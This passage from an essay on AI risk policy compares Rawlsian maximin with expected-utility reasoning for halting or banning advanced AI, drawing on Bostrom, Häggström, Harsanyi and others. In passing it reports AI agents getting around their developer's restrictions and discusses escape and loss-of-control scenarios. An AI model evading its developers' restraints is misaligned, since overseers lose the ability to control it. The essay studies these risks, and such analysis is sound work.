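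The switching probability also depends on the scores. If a halt lowered the safe-state score by only one point, the switching probability would be 1/61, or about 1.6%, and halting would be better in all five rows of the table. With the much larger loss from delay imagined earlier, the switching probability was about 39%, and proceeding would be better under all four of the researchers' figures. Whether the estimates are precise enough to settle the decision therefore depends on how much a halt gives up.

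### How far the condition holds

With the running example's scores, the condition on probabilities is largely but not completely met. Estimates vary with the wording of the question, informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more, and we have no record of similar cases to correct them. The plausible range extends well above and below 1/7. This easily meets Rawls's later standard, which requires only that the probabilities be somewhat unreliable. It probably also meets his original standard, since knowledge of whether p is above or below 1/7 seems "at best extremely insecure".

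The ignorance is not total, however. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) finds no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause extinction, but general agreement that it isn't zero. If half of the researchers who answer a survey put the chance at 10% or more, officials have some reason to think it is above one in a thousand, the cut-off imagined earlier for realistic threats. Supporters of a halt rely on that judgment when they count AI catastrophe as a realistic threat, so they can claim only that the estimates are too rough for deciding on a halt, not that they are worthless. Even that claim would be much weaker if a halt sacrificed very little, because most estimates would then be above the probability needed to justify it, though estimates ten times lower than the researchers' might still be below it.

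The evidence most likely to change this verdict is about single steps on the way to catastrophe. For people to lose control of AI, a system first has to escape its developers' restraints, so the probability of this kind of catastrophe can't be higher than the probability of escape. If tests showed convincingly that the chance of escape was below 1/7, this part of p would also be below 1/7, even if nobody knew what an escaped system would do. Officials would still have to add the chance of catastrophe by other routes, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. Evidence of frequent escapes would be less decisive. If the chance of escape was 50%, and the chance that an escape would lead to catastrophe was anywhere from 5% to 60%, p would be between 2.5% and 30%, a range that still includes the threshold.

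The tests would have to cover systems about as capable as the ones officials are worried about. OpenAI's agents got around the company's restrictions in July 2026, but that episode does not show how often a more capable successor, or the same agents under better safeguards, would escape. Agreement between experts and superforecasters would also be some evidence that their probabilities are reliable, provided they reached it by examining new evidence and not by copying one another's numbers.

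Sunstein observes that uncertainty can turn into risk as information comes in, which may be a reason to wait. American regulators have long had guidance to this effect, along with a warning that delay has drawbacks too. A conditional halt would give researchers time to study existing systems, but they could not test more capable ones until someone built them. If the chance of escape rises with capability, the most useful evidence about p would come from building the systems that the halt is meant to prevent.

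## Testing the other two conditions: what a halt gives up and what it guarantees

If halting gives up ten points, the estimates of p are too rough to settle whether to halt, but if it gives up only one, nearly all of them favor halting. Rawls's condition on gains concerns this loss, because it requires the chooser to care little about gains above the minimum she can be sure of. People who expect advanced AI to cure diseases and reverse aging care a great deal about those gains, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk they would justify.

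### Bostrom's case for building soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months, and if it succeeds she gains many years. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while humanity is not, since about 170,000 people die every day.

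Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. An *impersonal* view would also count everyone who might live in the future, and he leaves that analysis for later work.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

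(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33%.

All the average estimates of p in the last section, even the Harvard audience's 50.5%, are well below 97%. If that cut-off is right, break-even analysis settles the choice between launching and a permanent ban, even though p is uncertain.

A halt gives researchers time to make AI safer, so Bostrom asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Another year of waiting would lower the risk by two percentage points. But the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, which reduces an 80% chance of success by 2.5%, also two percentage points. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 20%. Bostrom's exact answer is to wait eight months.

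The best delay depends on the starting risk and on how people value future years. These figures are all based on the assumption that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| How people value future life | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
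| The same, and life after AI is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds less than the one before | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting later years favors delay because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while the danger of the launch is close. The prospect of better lives after AI favors launching sooner. Waiting achieves nothing if safety work makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Bostrom finds that very long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and progress is slow but steady.

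Giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of the old and sick can't wait. Bostrom thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. The best date would be much later if living past about seventy added little value, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

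The later models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separate the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, they reduce the risk by 70% a year for nearly four months, then by 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If AGI is ten years away, safety work is slow until then, and the starting risk is 20%, someone who could also control the pace of development would build AGI at once and then take the same pause.

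Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that a launch date that depends on safety test results is better than a fixed one. He does not claim that his models justify any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of using the person-affecting view to protect himself, because he can always attribute reckless conclusions to the view. Bostrom replied in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a better one, so it is worth knowing what follows from it. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means his numbers show only what living people would gain in years and quality of life, not what a government should do.

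Even living people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had argued that love for children roughly cancels out, since people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. This answer covers only people alive now, and many of them also care whether anyone comes after them.

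Another commenter calculated that, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a purely selfish person would do best to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to give up 10% of that for future generations could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and still expect to live about 1,008 years. A person who cares only a little about posterity would therefore reject Bostrom's timetable, at least if she values years in the distant future as much as years now.

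Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objects that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Porter and Gibbons would add that nobody would agree to such a policy without knowing which generation she belonged to. Bostrom replies that governments mostly look after their living citizens, and may even leave future generations worse off by running up debt. That may be how governments behave, but it gives little reason to think they should.

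Person-affecting views also face the well-known *non-identity problem*. Some of these views permit creating a person whose life is barely good instead of a different person whose life would be wonderful. A policy on AI would affect who is born, so those views would permit creating people who live barely good lives under the control of machines. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, some philosophers now accept that verdict and others have developed person-affecting views that avoid it, so the problem is less decisive than it once seemed.

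Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. A patient decides about her own operation, but a failed launch of superintelligence would kill people who never agreed to it, including people who would happily have lived out their remaining forty years.

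Another reply uses Bostrom's remark that x could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In that case, a policy certain to kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 more years would do as well on his first test as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom answers that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both points are right, but a test that rates the two policies equally leaves out much of what people object to.

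The most important reply on Rawls's condition is that some of the gains don't depend on superintelligence. A halt would stop developers from building more capable AI, but medical research would continue with the help of existing AI systems. Several commenters complained that Bostrom treats other routes to longer life as a side issue. He accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that this progress has been slow so far. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, if medicine cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause at a 50% risk would be 6.3 years.

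### Converting years of life into scores

Bostrom's cut-offs convert to the scale of the running example. A world without advanced AI scores 60 for someone who would accept at most a 40% chance of extinction to get AI that goes well, and 3 for someone who would accept up to 97%. The two discounted rows below apply his 3% discount rate to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Average life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk | Score of a world without advanced AI |
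|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 3 |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted | 44% | 56 |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 72% | 28 |
| 60 years | 33% | 67 |

The stipulated score of 60 is therefore close to what Bostrom's model gives when people discount the future and AI makes life longer but not better. But it is far too high for someone who values her thousandth year as much as her next one.

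In his model, the ten points lost to a halt also correspond to a delay of a little over four years followed by a safe launch. The future loses that much value because about one person in ten dies while waiting. With discounting, the same loss takes nearly five years. A ten-year delay loses about 20 points with or without discounting.

But if a world without advanced AI scores only 3, a halt loses ten points when building is safe and gains only three when it is unsafe. Halting is then better only if p is above 10/13, about 77%. If that world scores 56, the threshold is about 15%, close to the original 1/7. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his opponents could therefore come from how much they value years of life centuries away, a question on which few people have a settled opinion.

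### The triviality objection

Sunstein thinks that assuming little is lost risks making the defense of maximin trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should pay it, and they wouldn't need a special rule to justify doing so. He also imagines two options that could both give everyone a wonderful life. At worst, one leaves two people with lives that are only nearly wonderful, while the other leaves everyone with a horrible life. Almost any rule would favor the safer option. But he says real policy seldom looks like this, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

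The objection no longer holds when caution means a real but modest loss and p could be above or below the switching probability. The running example is such a case if ten points counts as a modest loss.

Sunstein proposes that regulators decide whether to use maximin through a rough comparison of costs and benefits, which doesn't require probabilities. They should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. In his example, one option has outcomes of 10 and −5 and the other has 15 and −6, so maximin gives up five points at the top to save one at the bottom. If these numbers are utilities, the switching probability is 5/(5 + 1), so the cautious option has the higher expected utility only if the bad outcome is more than about 83% likely. The halt is a much better trade-off, giving up 10 points to save 60, while the ban gives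 up 40 to save 60.

He applies the same test to a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favors banning it, but a regulator who compared expected dollar values would ban it only if she were more than 99% sure it would turn out badly.

Comparing what a halt gives up with what it protects requires a scale on which people can say how much better one outcome is than another. Sunstein quotes Kelsey's remark that words like "large" and "small" have no meaning when outcomes are only ranked. Boyer-Kassem would allow a supporter of precaution to refuse to put extinction on the same scale as other losses, but a supporter who does so can't also claim that a halt sacrifices little by comparison. She would have to defend maximin without Rawls's condition on gains, which Rawls himself would not do.

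### Whether AI catastrophe is an outcome one can hardly accept

Human extinction seems clearly to meet Rawls's condition that the rejected alternatives have outcomes one could hardly accept. Bostrom's point that everyone alive will die anyway makes this slightly less clear, since an AI that killed everyone would mostly be bringing deaths forward. But it would take decades from the average person and nearly a whole life from a small child, and nobody would be left to remember them.

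One commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about extinction in the simplest way did not consider it uniquely bad. But an outcome doesn't have to be uniquely bad to be hard to accept. A war that killed half of humanity would be hard to accept too.

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have a more radical doubt about whether it would be a catastrophe for AI to replace humanity. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would prevent everything valuable that life might have achieved, but an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilization of its own, with minds that think and perhaps feel. If those minds matter as much as ours do, the future would still contain a great deal of value. They argue that insisting on human survivors favors our own species, and that one generation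 of people already gives way to another without disaster.

Four speakers quoted in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, argue that machines could carry life from Earth, along with humanity's legacy, to other planets, because machines can hibernate and repair themselves. Life on several planets would be harder to wipe out. One can accept all this without thinking it acceptable for AI to replace people, since machines could carry humans' descendants too.

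The weak point in the argument for AI successors is that nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would value anything worth valuing. Its defenders answer that AI might also produce more value than people do, and they may be right. But a decision-maker who cannot tell whether a civilization would contain any happiness has little reason to count on it, and under maximin she would plan for the case in which it contains none.

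The argument concerns the value of the distant future, and its defenders usually agree that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. A government responsible for those people could hardly accept extinction, whatever came afterwards.

Permanent loss of control is harder to judge because it could take many forms. People might live comfortably under machines that look after them, and someone who is now very poor might prefer that to her present life. People might also live in permanent servitude. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper feared that a few powerful people would use the AI to dominate everyone else, an outcome that his comparison of long life with sudden death omits. The condition concerns only what the rejected option could lead to, so a realistic possibility of servitude is enough to meet it.

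### The minimum for people who are ill, old or poor

The minimum that a halt protects also has to be acceptable. For a comfortable person in good health, life without advanced AI is plainly acceptable, because it is the life she has now.

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about one chance in 300 of dying during a five-year halt, while a patient with a 50% chance of surviving each year has about a 3% chance of living through it. With either a halt or building, the worst outcome for the patient is an early death. If he cares only about himself, maximin ranks the two options equally and leximin favors building, since only building offers him a cure in time. Sunstein similarly favors the option with the far better upside when two options have about equally bad worst outcomes.

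Many dying people care about others, and a dying grandfather might gladly forgo a small chance of a cure to spare his grandchildren a large chance of extinction. But he would be making a sacrifice. The halt doesn't guarantee him a satisfactory minimum, and a government can't describe it as doing so.

Rawls's standard of fairness makes the difficulty worse. A government that put the worst off first would give special weight to dying patients and the very poor, which Bostrom argues is a reason to build sooner. Choosing by worst outcomes favors a halt, so the two ideas called "maximin" can support opposite policies.

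The case of the poor is less clear than that of the dying, because the poor may not receive the gains. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would hardly rise, and everyone else would have borne the risk for nothing. Governments could also meet some of the poor's needs without superintelligence, since many poor people die of diseases that doctors can already treat.

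The minimum a halt guarantees depends partly on what governments do during it. If they spent more on medicine and made full use of existing AI systems, fewer people would die waiting, and the halt would come closer to meeting Rawls's conditions. Bostrom agrees that if people became individually and collectively safe, the interests of those now alive would favor much slower AI development. Until then, the condition holds for most healthy people and fails for many of the sick, so any government that halts is choosing between the interests of the two groups.

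### The ban compared with the halt

A permanent ban and a conditional halt guarantee the same minimum in the running example, but if building is safe, the ban gives up 40 points and the halt gives up 10. A legislature that compared each with proceeding would need to think p was above 40% to prefer the ban but only above 1/7 to prefer the halt. The claim that people care little about the points they give up is at least arguable for 10 points, but it is hard to defend for 40 when the whole distance from extinction to the best outcome is 100.

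Read strictly, Rawls's condition covers everything above the guaranteed minimum, so it would depend on whether people care about the 40 points between 60 and 100, whichever form the precaution takes. But his reason for the condition is that further gains are not worth a gamble. A conditional halt postpones most of those gains, so the only reason to gamble is the ten points it gives up for good. It therefore serves the condition's purpose much better than the ban does, even though both have the same worst outcome.

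This advantage lasts only if somebody eventually lifts the halt. Bostrom warns that a brief pause could harden into a permanent ban. A society that meant to launch might put it off each time the date arrived. Even if nobody procrastinated, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. He thinks the danger is greatest if one international body controls the timing, because development could not then continue elsewhere.

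Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the halt would never end even though building was safe. In the table, the halt's expected score in the safe state then falls from 90 to 80, and the switching probability rises from 1/7 to 1/4. The two policies are also less distinct in practice than in the table. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but according to Bostrom they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

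A single secret laboratory could also defeat the guarantee by lowering the worst outcome of halting to 0, the same as that of proceeding. Leximin still favors the halt if a secret builder is only a possibility, because in the unsafe state the world would survive whenever the halt held, whereas proceeding would always end in extinction. But a supporter who relies on this is defending a better chance of securing the minimum rather than a guarantee of it.

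Bostrom's late pause is meant to keep both the gains and the protection, but its guarantee is even weaker because somebody must first build the dangerous system. He models the danger as a single launch but admits there may be no such moment. An AI could get out of control before anyone intends to deploy it, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that a developer's own restrictions can fail.

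Competition limits the length of a late pause too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that must keep the danger below a fixed ceiling and finish its pause before rivals catch up. In one scenario, even a pause that began immediately would need 35.5 months of safety work, and the developer's lead allows only 12. On Bostrom's assumptions, a worldwide halt of 35.5 months would give up about seven points if building were safe, less than the running example allows. If a developer paused alone for that long, its rivals would overtake it before it finished the work.

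## Checking the verdict against expected utility

Even a worldwide halt would only partly meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin. A legislature might decide that this is close enough and use it. Many economists would tell the legislature to use expected utility instead, because they think it is the better guide whenever the two rules lead to different choices.

Harsanyi made the best-known version of this argument in his 1975 review of *A Theory of Justice*. He recalls that from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s most theorists favored maximin or a similar rule for choices under uncertainty, until they noticed how often such rules lead to unacceptable decisions. Near the end he lists dilemmas that technology might soon bring, including "robots and computers truly competitive with humans", as a reason to choose the right moral rules.

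### The job in Chicago

Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts tomorrow, so you would have to fly, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if you stay and death if you go. Under maximin you must stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the Chicago job. Harsanyi calls this conclusion highly irrational and adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

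The running example has the same structure. If p is one in a million, proceeding has an expected utility of 99.9999 and the conditional halt has 89.99997. Leximin still picks the halt, giving up almost ten points. On the table's scale, the chooser rates that loss as bad as a 10% risk of extinction, and she accepts it to remove a risk 100,000 times smaller.

Harsanyi attributes the problem to maximin's discontinuity. Under expected utility, proceeding is worth 100 − 100p, which rises smoothly to 100 as p, the probability of the unsafe state, falls to zero. Under maximin, proceeding is worth 0 for every positive p and jumps to 100 only when p is exactly zero, because the unsafe state is then excluded. Harsanyi thinks it is extremely irrational to let a disaster completely determine your choice no matter how unlikely you think it is.

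A supporter of maximin could deny that continuity matters and hold that extinction is too bad to risk at any odds, but someone who followed that rule could not leave the house. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) notes that even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He puts the chance above one in 10³⁰. A workable version of maximin therefore needs some lower limit on the risks that count, such as Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic.

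### Whether Rawls's conditions answer the example

The Chicago case shows that it would be irrational to use maximin for every choice. Rawls agreed, and the case doesn't meet his conditions for using the rule. Airlines' accident records give you a reliable probability of a crash, and you care a great deal about the better job. Only the condition on unacceptable alternatives holds, since you might die.

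A closer parallel to AI is a new type of aircraft that has never flown. Engineers' estimates of the chance of a crash run from under 1% to more than half, the Chicago job will probably still be open after some tests, and everyone on Earth is on board whether or not they want to go. Few people would think it irrational to wait.

Harsanyi's second argument is harder to answer by appealing to Rawls's conditions. He concedes that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when it does as well, or nearly as well, as expected utility. When the two differ substantially, he thinks maximin gives bad advice. *Egalitarianism as Prudence* criticizes Rawls's conditions from a different angle. If outcomes worse than the guaranteed minimum are unacceptable and you don't care about better ones, it cannot matter how probable they are. On this view, maximin is not only wrong when the conditions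 fail but also unnecessary when they hold perfectly, which makes the discussion of maximin and uncertainty a "red herring".

Rawls's conditions for using maximin hold only imperfectly for AI, which leaves room for real disagreement. If p is 10%, halting scores three points less than proceeding, and if p is 5%, it scores six and a half points less. Harsanyi would count these losses against maximin, but they are losses only to someone who knows p. If officials know only that p is between 1% and 50%, halting could score anywhere from more than nine points below proceeding to 25 points above it. Appealing to Rawls's conditions answers Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago and shows that a legislature facing a known one-in-a-million risk should proceed, but it doesn't show that a legislature facing the actual estimates for AI should halt.

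### Acting as if the worst were nearly certain

Like Friedman, Harsanyi thinks that people's choices imply probabilities. He imagines offering you a choice of two free bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the other pays the same if he loses. It would be foolish to refuse both, since some chance of $100 is better than none. If you take the first bet, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning were at least one half. In the same way, he argues, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. If this leads to a foolish decision, she can't defend it by saying that she never assigned a probability.

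We can infer much less than that from one decision to halt AI, which in the running example fits any p above 1/7. But Harsanyi is right to the extent that leximin would make a minister halt almost regardless of what halting sacrificed. Suppose that halting left the world with a score of 1, whether or not building was safe. Leximin would still pick the halt, because 1 is more than the 0 that building could lead to, while an expected-utility chooser would halt only if p were above 99%.

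Taken literally, though, his claim is false. Suppose there are two ways to build advanced AI and exactly one is safe, but we don't know which. Each scores 100 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, and a world without advanced AI scores 40. Maximin favors not building it, because the worst case is then 40 rather than 0. But whatever probabilities we assign, one of the two methods has at least an even chance of being safe, so its expected utility is at least 50. No probabilities make not building advanced AI the best choice by expected utility, so overestimating the chance of the worst case can't explain why someone follows maximin here.

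That shows she doesn't hold an absurd belief, but it is a weak defense. By her own scores, she would accept a gamble with a known 50% chance of extinction rather than settle for 40. She refuses only because she doesn't know which method is safe, and she could largely overcome this problem by tossing a coin to choose between them, which would give her the even odds she would accept.

The election bet is also limited, because it shows only whether you put the candidate's chance in the upper or lower half of the range. A finer figure would take many consistent choices, and people's choices often aren't consistent. Peres describes Daniel Ellsberg's classic demonstration of this. One urn holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones. Another holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and also when white wins $10. Their first choice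 makes sense only if the second urn has fewer than 51 red balls, and their second only if it has more. Many stick to both choices even after they notice the conflict.

Harsanyi would answer that such people are making a mistake. His theorem covers only choosers who meet certain consistency requirements, such as having transitive preferences. This is a fair answer, but the theorem doesn't determine which probability a consistent chooser should have. A legislator can learn from it that she must act as if p were above or below 1/7, but not which.

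### The charge of infinite risk aversion

Some economists describe maximin as an extreme attitude to risk. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, showed how to get from average utility to maximin by turning up a single dial. A person who might turn out to be anyone in a society of n people, with levels of well-being u₁ to uₙ, could judge that society by

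[(u₁⁻ᵃ + u₂⁻ᵃ + … + uₙ⁻ᵃ) / n]^(−1/a),

where a is a positive number that measures her aversion to risk. (Arrow leaves out the n, which does not change the ranking.) Raising a small number to a negative power gives a large one, so the worst-off people have the most influence on the sum, and their influence grows with a.

A person with no aversion to risk would value an even chance of 10 or 100 at its average, 55. Someone with a = 1 would trade the gamble for a guaranteed amount of about 18, someone with a = 2 for about 14, and someone with a = 10 for less than 11. As a grows without limit, this amount approaches 10, the worst outcome, so maximin is the rule of someone with infinite risk aversion.

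Arrow also thought Rawls was wrong to say that average utility assumes indifference to risk. In the versions that Harsanyi and others defended, the utilities come from people's choices among gambles, so they already reflect how much people dislike risk. The scores in the running example work the same way. Someone who dreads extinction can give a world without advanced AI a score of 90 or 99 instead of 60, and expected utility will then favor caution without any special rule.

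The public finance economist Richard Musgrave took a milder view. According to *Musgrave’s few words on Pigou, Bentham, and Rawls*, he wrote in 1994 that maximin "may be interpreted as involving extreme risk aversion". He also doubted whether attitudes to risk were a good way to think about distributive justice. He thought people who had already agreed to be impartial could go straight to a fair distribution of taxes without imagining a veil of ignorance.

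In *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (1974), Rawls treated risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption". The parties would look cautious because they were trustees protecting other people's basic liberties and decent standard of living, not because they were unusually timid. Officials deciding about AI could justify caution in a similar way, since most of the lives at stake are not their own.

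A more direct reply is that aversion to risk describes how someone chooses among gambles whose odds she knows. A captain who sails through a strait with a known danger of one in 10,000, but not through an uncharted one, is not infinitely averse to risk, as the economists' label implies, because he would then have avoided the first strait too. Arrow's formula also uses an equal chance of being each person, which Rawls denies that the parties have.

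The reply is sound for a chooser who knows nothing about the odds, but it weakens as she learns more. Suppose tests showed that p was between 0.1% and 5%. Leximin would still pick the halt, although every value in that range is below 1/7. She could no longer justify that choice by her ignorance of the odds, and only extreme risk aversion or a much worse score for extinction would explain it.

### Equal probabilities

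Harsanyi published his own version of the original position before Rawls published his. Harsanyi thought that a person makes a moral judgment about a society when she chooses as if she had the same chance of being each of its members. Rawls tried to block this argument for average utility. Harsanyi gives two justifications for the equal chances. One is the *principle of indifference*, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. The other is the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight.

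Rawls argued that a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replies that if an ancestor had given excessive priority to the worst-off, every other descendant could complain, for instance because the policy had deprived him of a life-saving drug. Harsanyi also sees no rational justification for treating the lowest position in society as the one you are almost sure to occupy.

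Gustafsson (2018) notes in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that much of the discussion of Rawls's argument concerns whether he can plausibly deny the parties probabilities about who they are. Arrow, who defended average utility on other points, thought the assumption of an equal chance of being anyone was open to objection when people have different utility functions. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* rejects a version of this assumption that the philosopher Lara Buchak adopts in her own theory.

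In the AI case, assigning equal probabilities to the safe and unsafe states makes p 50%, so proceeding has an expected utility of 50 and halting has 75. Oddly, the equal-probability rule that Harsanyi preferred to maximin would then recommend a halt by a wide margin. But this result depends on how the chooser divides up the possibilities.

| Possibilities treated as equally likely | p | Proceed | Conditional halt |
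|---|---|---|---|
| Safe; unsafe | 1/2 | 50 | 75 |
| Safe; unsafe because AI escapes; unsafe because an army loses control of it | 2/3 | 33 | 70 |
| Safe for any of nine reasons; unsafe | 1/10 | 90 | 87 |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. Someone who wants to proceed can list more ways for things to go well, and someone who wants a halt can do the same with bad outcomes. Leximin picks the halt in every row, though when the worst outcomes were tied, its verdict also depended on how the outcomes were listed.

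This objection is much stronger for AI than for the original position. A society is already divided into people, which gives a natural list of positions to treat as equally likely, but there is no such list of AI futures. Harsanyi's moral justification does not carry over either, because it rests on the equal importance of people, and possible futures have no interests to weigh. Equal probabilities are a poor basis for either building or halting, so an expected-utility chooser has to take p from the evidence, even though that evidence is weak.

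### Large choices and small ones

Rawls also tried to limit maximin by scale. In 1974 he called it "a macro not a micro principle" and wrote that nobody should use it to decide how a doctor treats patients or a university treats its students. He meant maximin as a standard of fairness, which puts the worst-off people first, and he was answering examples from Harsanyi. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under that standard, the drug goes to the patient with cancer, who is worse off.

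Harsanyi calls Rawls's defense "singularly inept". He says the same question arises when a country divides its doctors and hospitals among several hundred thousand patients. If moral principles depend on scale, he asks, at what number of people do they change, and why there? His examples concern dividing goods among people, so the exchange settles nothing about the flight to Chicago. Someone defending a halt might still hope to use Rawls's reply, since the choice about AI is on the largest scale.

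The number of people at risk is not a good reason to switch rules. If a million people each fly to a better job at a one-in-a-million risk of death, about one of them dies, and it would be strange to ground them all because there are so many. AI catastrophe is different because everyone shares a single gamble and nobody would be left to recover from losing it. Switching rules only when everyone is at risk at least avoids an arbitrary threshold. But a chooser can allow for these differences within expected utility by giving extinction a far lower utility than the sum of many separate deaths would suggest.

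### How bad extinction is

The running example puts extinction at 0. Someone who also cared about the loss of all future generations might keep the other scores and put extinction at −1,000. Proceeding is then worth

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p,

and the halt is still worth 90 − 30p. The halt is better when 1,070p is greater than 10, that is, when p is above about 0.9%. The switching probability has fallen from 14% to less than 1%, though the chooser is still using expected utility.

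| Score for extinction | Highest risk of extinction she would accept to get AI that goes well instead of no advanced AI | Switching probability for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 14% |
| −100 | 20% | 5.9% |
| −1,000 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| −10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column shows what the scores mean. A person can test whether −1,000 is right for her by asking whether she would accept a 3.6% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 96.4% chance that AI goes well. Many people would probably find even that risk too high.

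If extinction is scored at −1,000, expected utility favors a halt at every one of the researchers' averages. At their lowest median, 5%, proceeding scores 45 and halting scores 88.5. Disputes about how much value a delay loses also matter much less. If the halt gave up 20 points instead of 10, roughly what Bostrom's model implies for a ten-year delay, the switching probability would still be only 1.9%. Only someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, as some skilled forecasters do, would have a reason to proceed.

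The case for such a low score rests largely on people who don't yet exist. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in the future, more than a million times as many as are alive now. Suppose each of them counts as much as a living person and has as much to gain or lose. A delay harms only the people who live through it, because later generations still get the full benefits of AI, while extinction takes 60 points from every generation. The switching probability for the halt therefore drops to about one in 7.5 million. For the permanent ban it stays at 40%, because a ban also deprives every future generation of the 40 points AI would have added. Concern for the distant future greatly strengthens the case for a temporary halt, but not for a permanent one.

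Not everyone would count future people in this way. Bostrom's paper on timing uses a person-affecting view, under which they don't count, and those who think AI successors could carry on what matters would assign a smaller loss to extinction. Häggström has some sympathy with concern for the distant future but now considers it an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone alive today within a few years.

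Expected utility therefore needs a number for how bad extinction is, and people disagree about that number at least as much as they do about p. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, and it gives the same verdict in every row of the table.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Once extinction has a very low score, minute probabilities start to matter. Häggström illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about to come out when he wrote. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be

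8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,

which he calls a great many corpses for a single product. Counting 10¹⁶ future people, the figure rises to 10 billion.

He is reluctant to base a prohibition on this calculation. It multiplies a tiny number by a huge one, as Pascal's wager does, and decision theorists have never agreed on when that is legitimate. If he included the largest estimates of the future population, which assume that people colonize space or live as computer programs, even a probability of one in 10³⁰ would produce trillions of expected deaths, and crossing the street would again be forbidden. He thinks that 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he won't call the risk impermissible or say how large the benefits would have to be to justify it. His objection to present AI development doesn't depend on the answer, because he judges the actual risk to be at least 10%.

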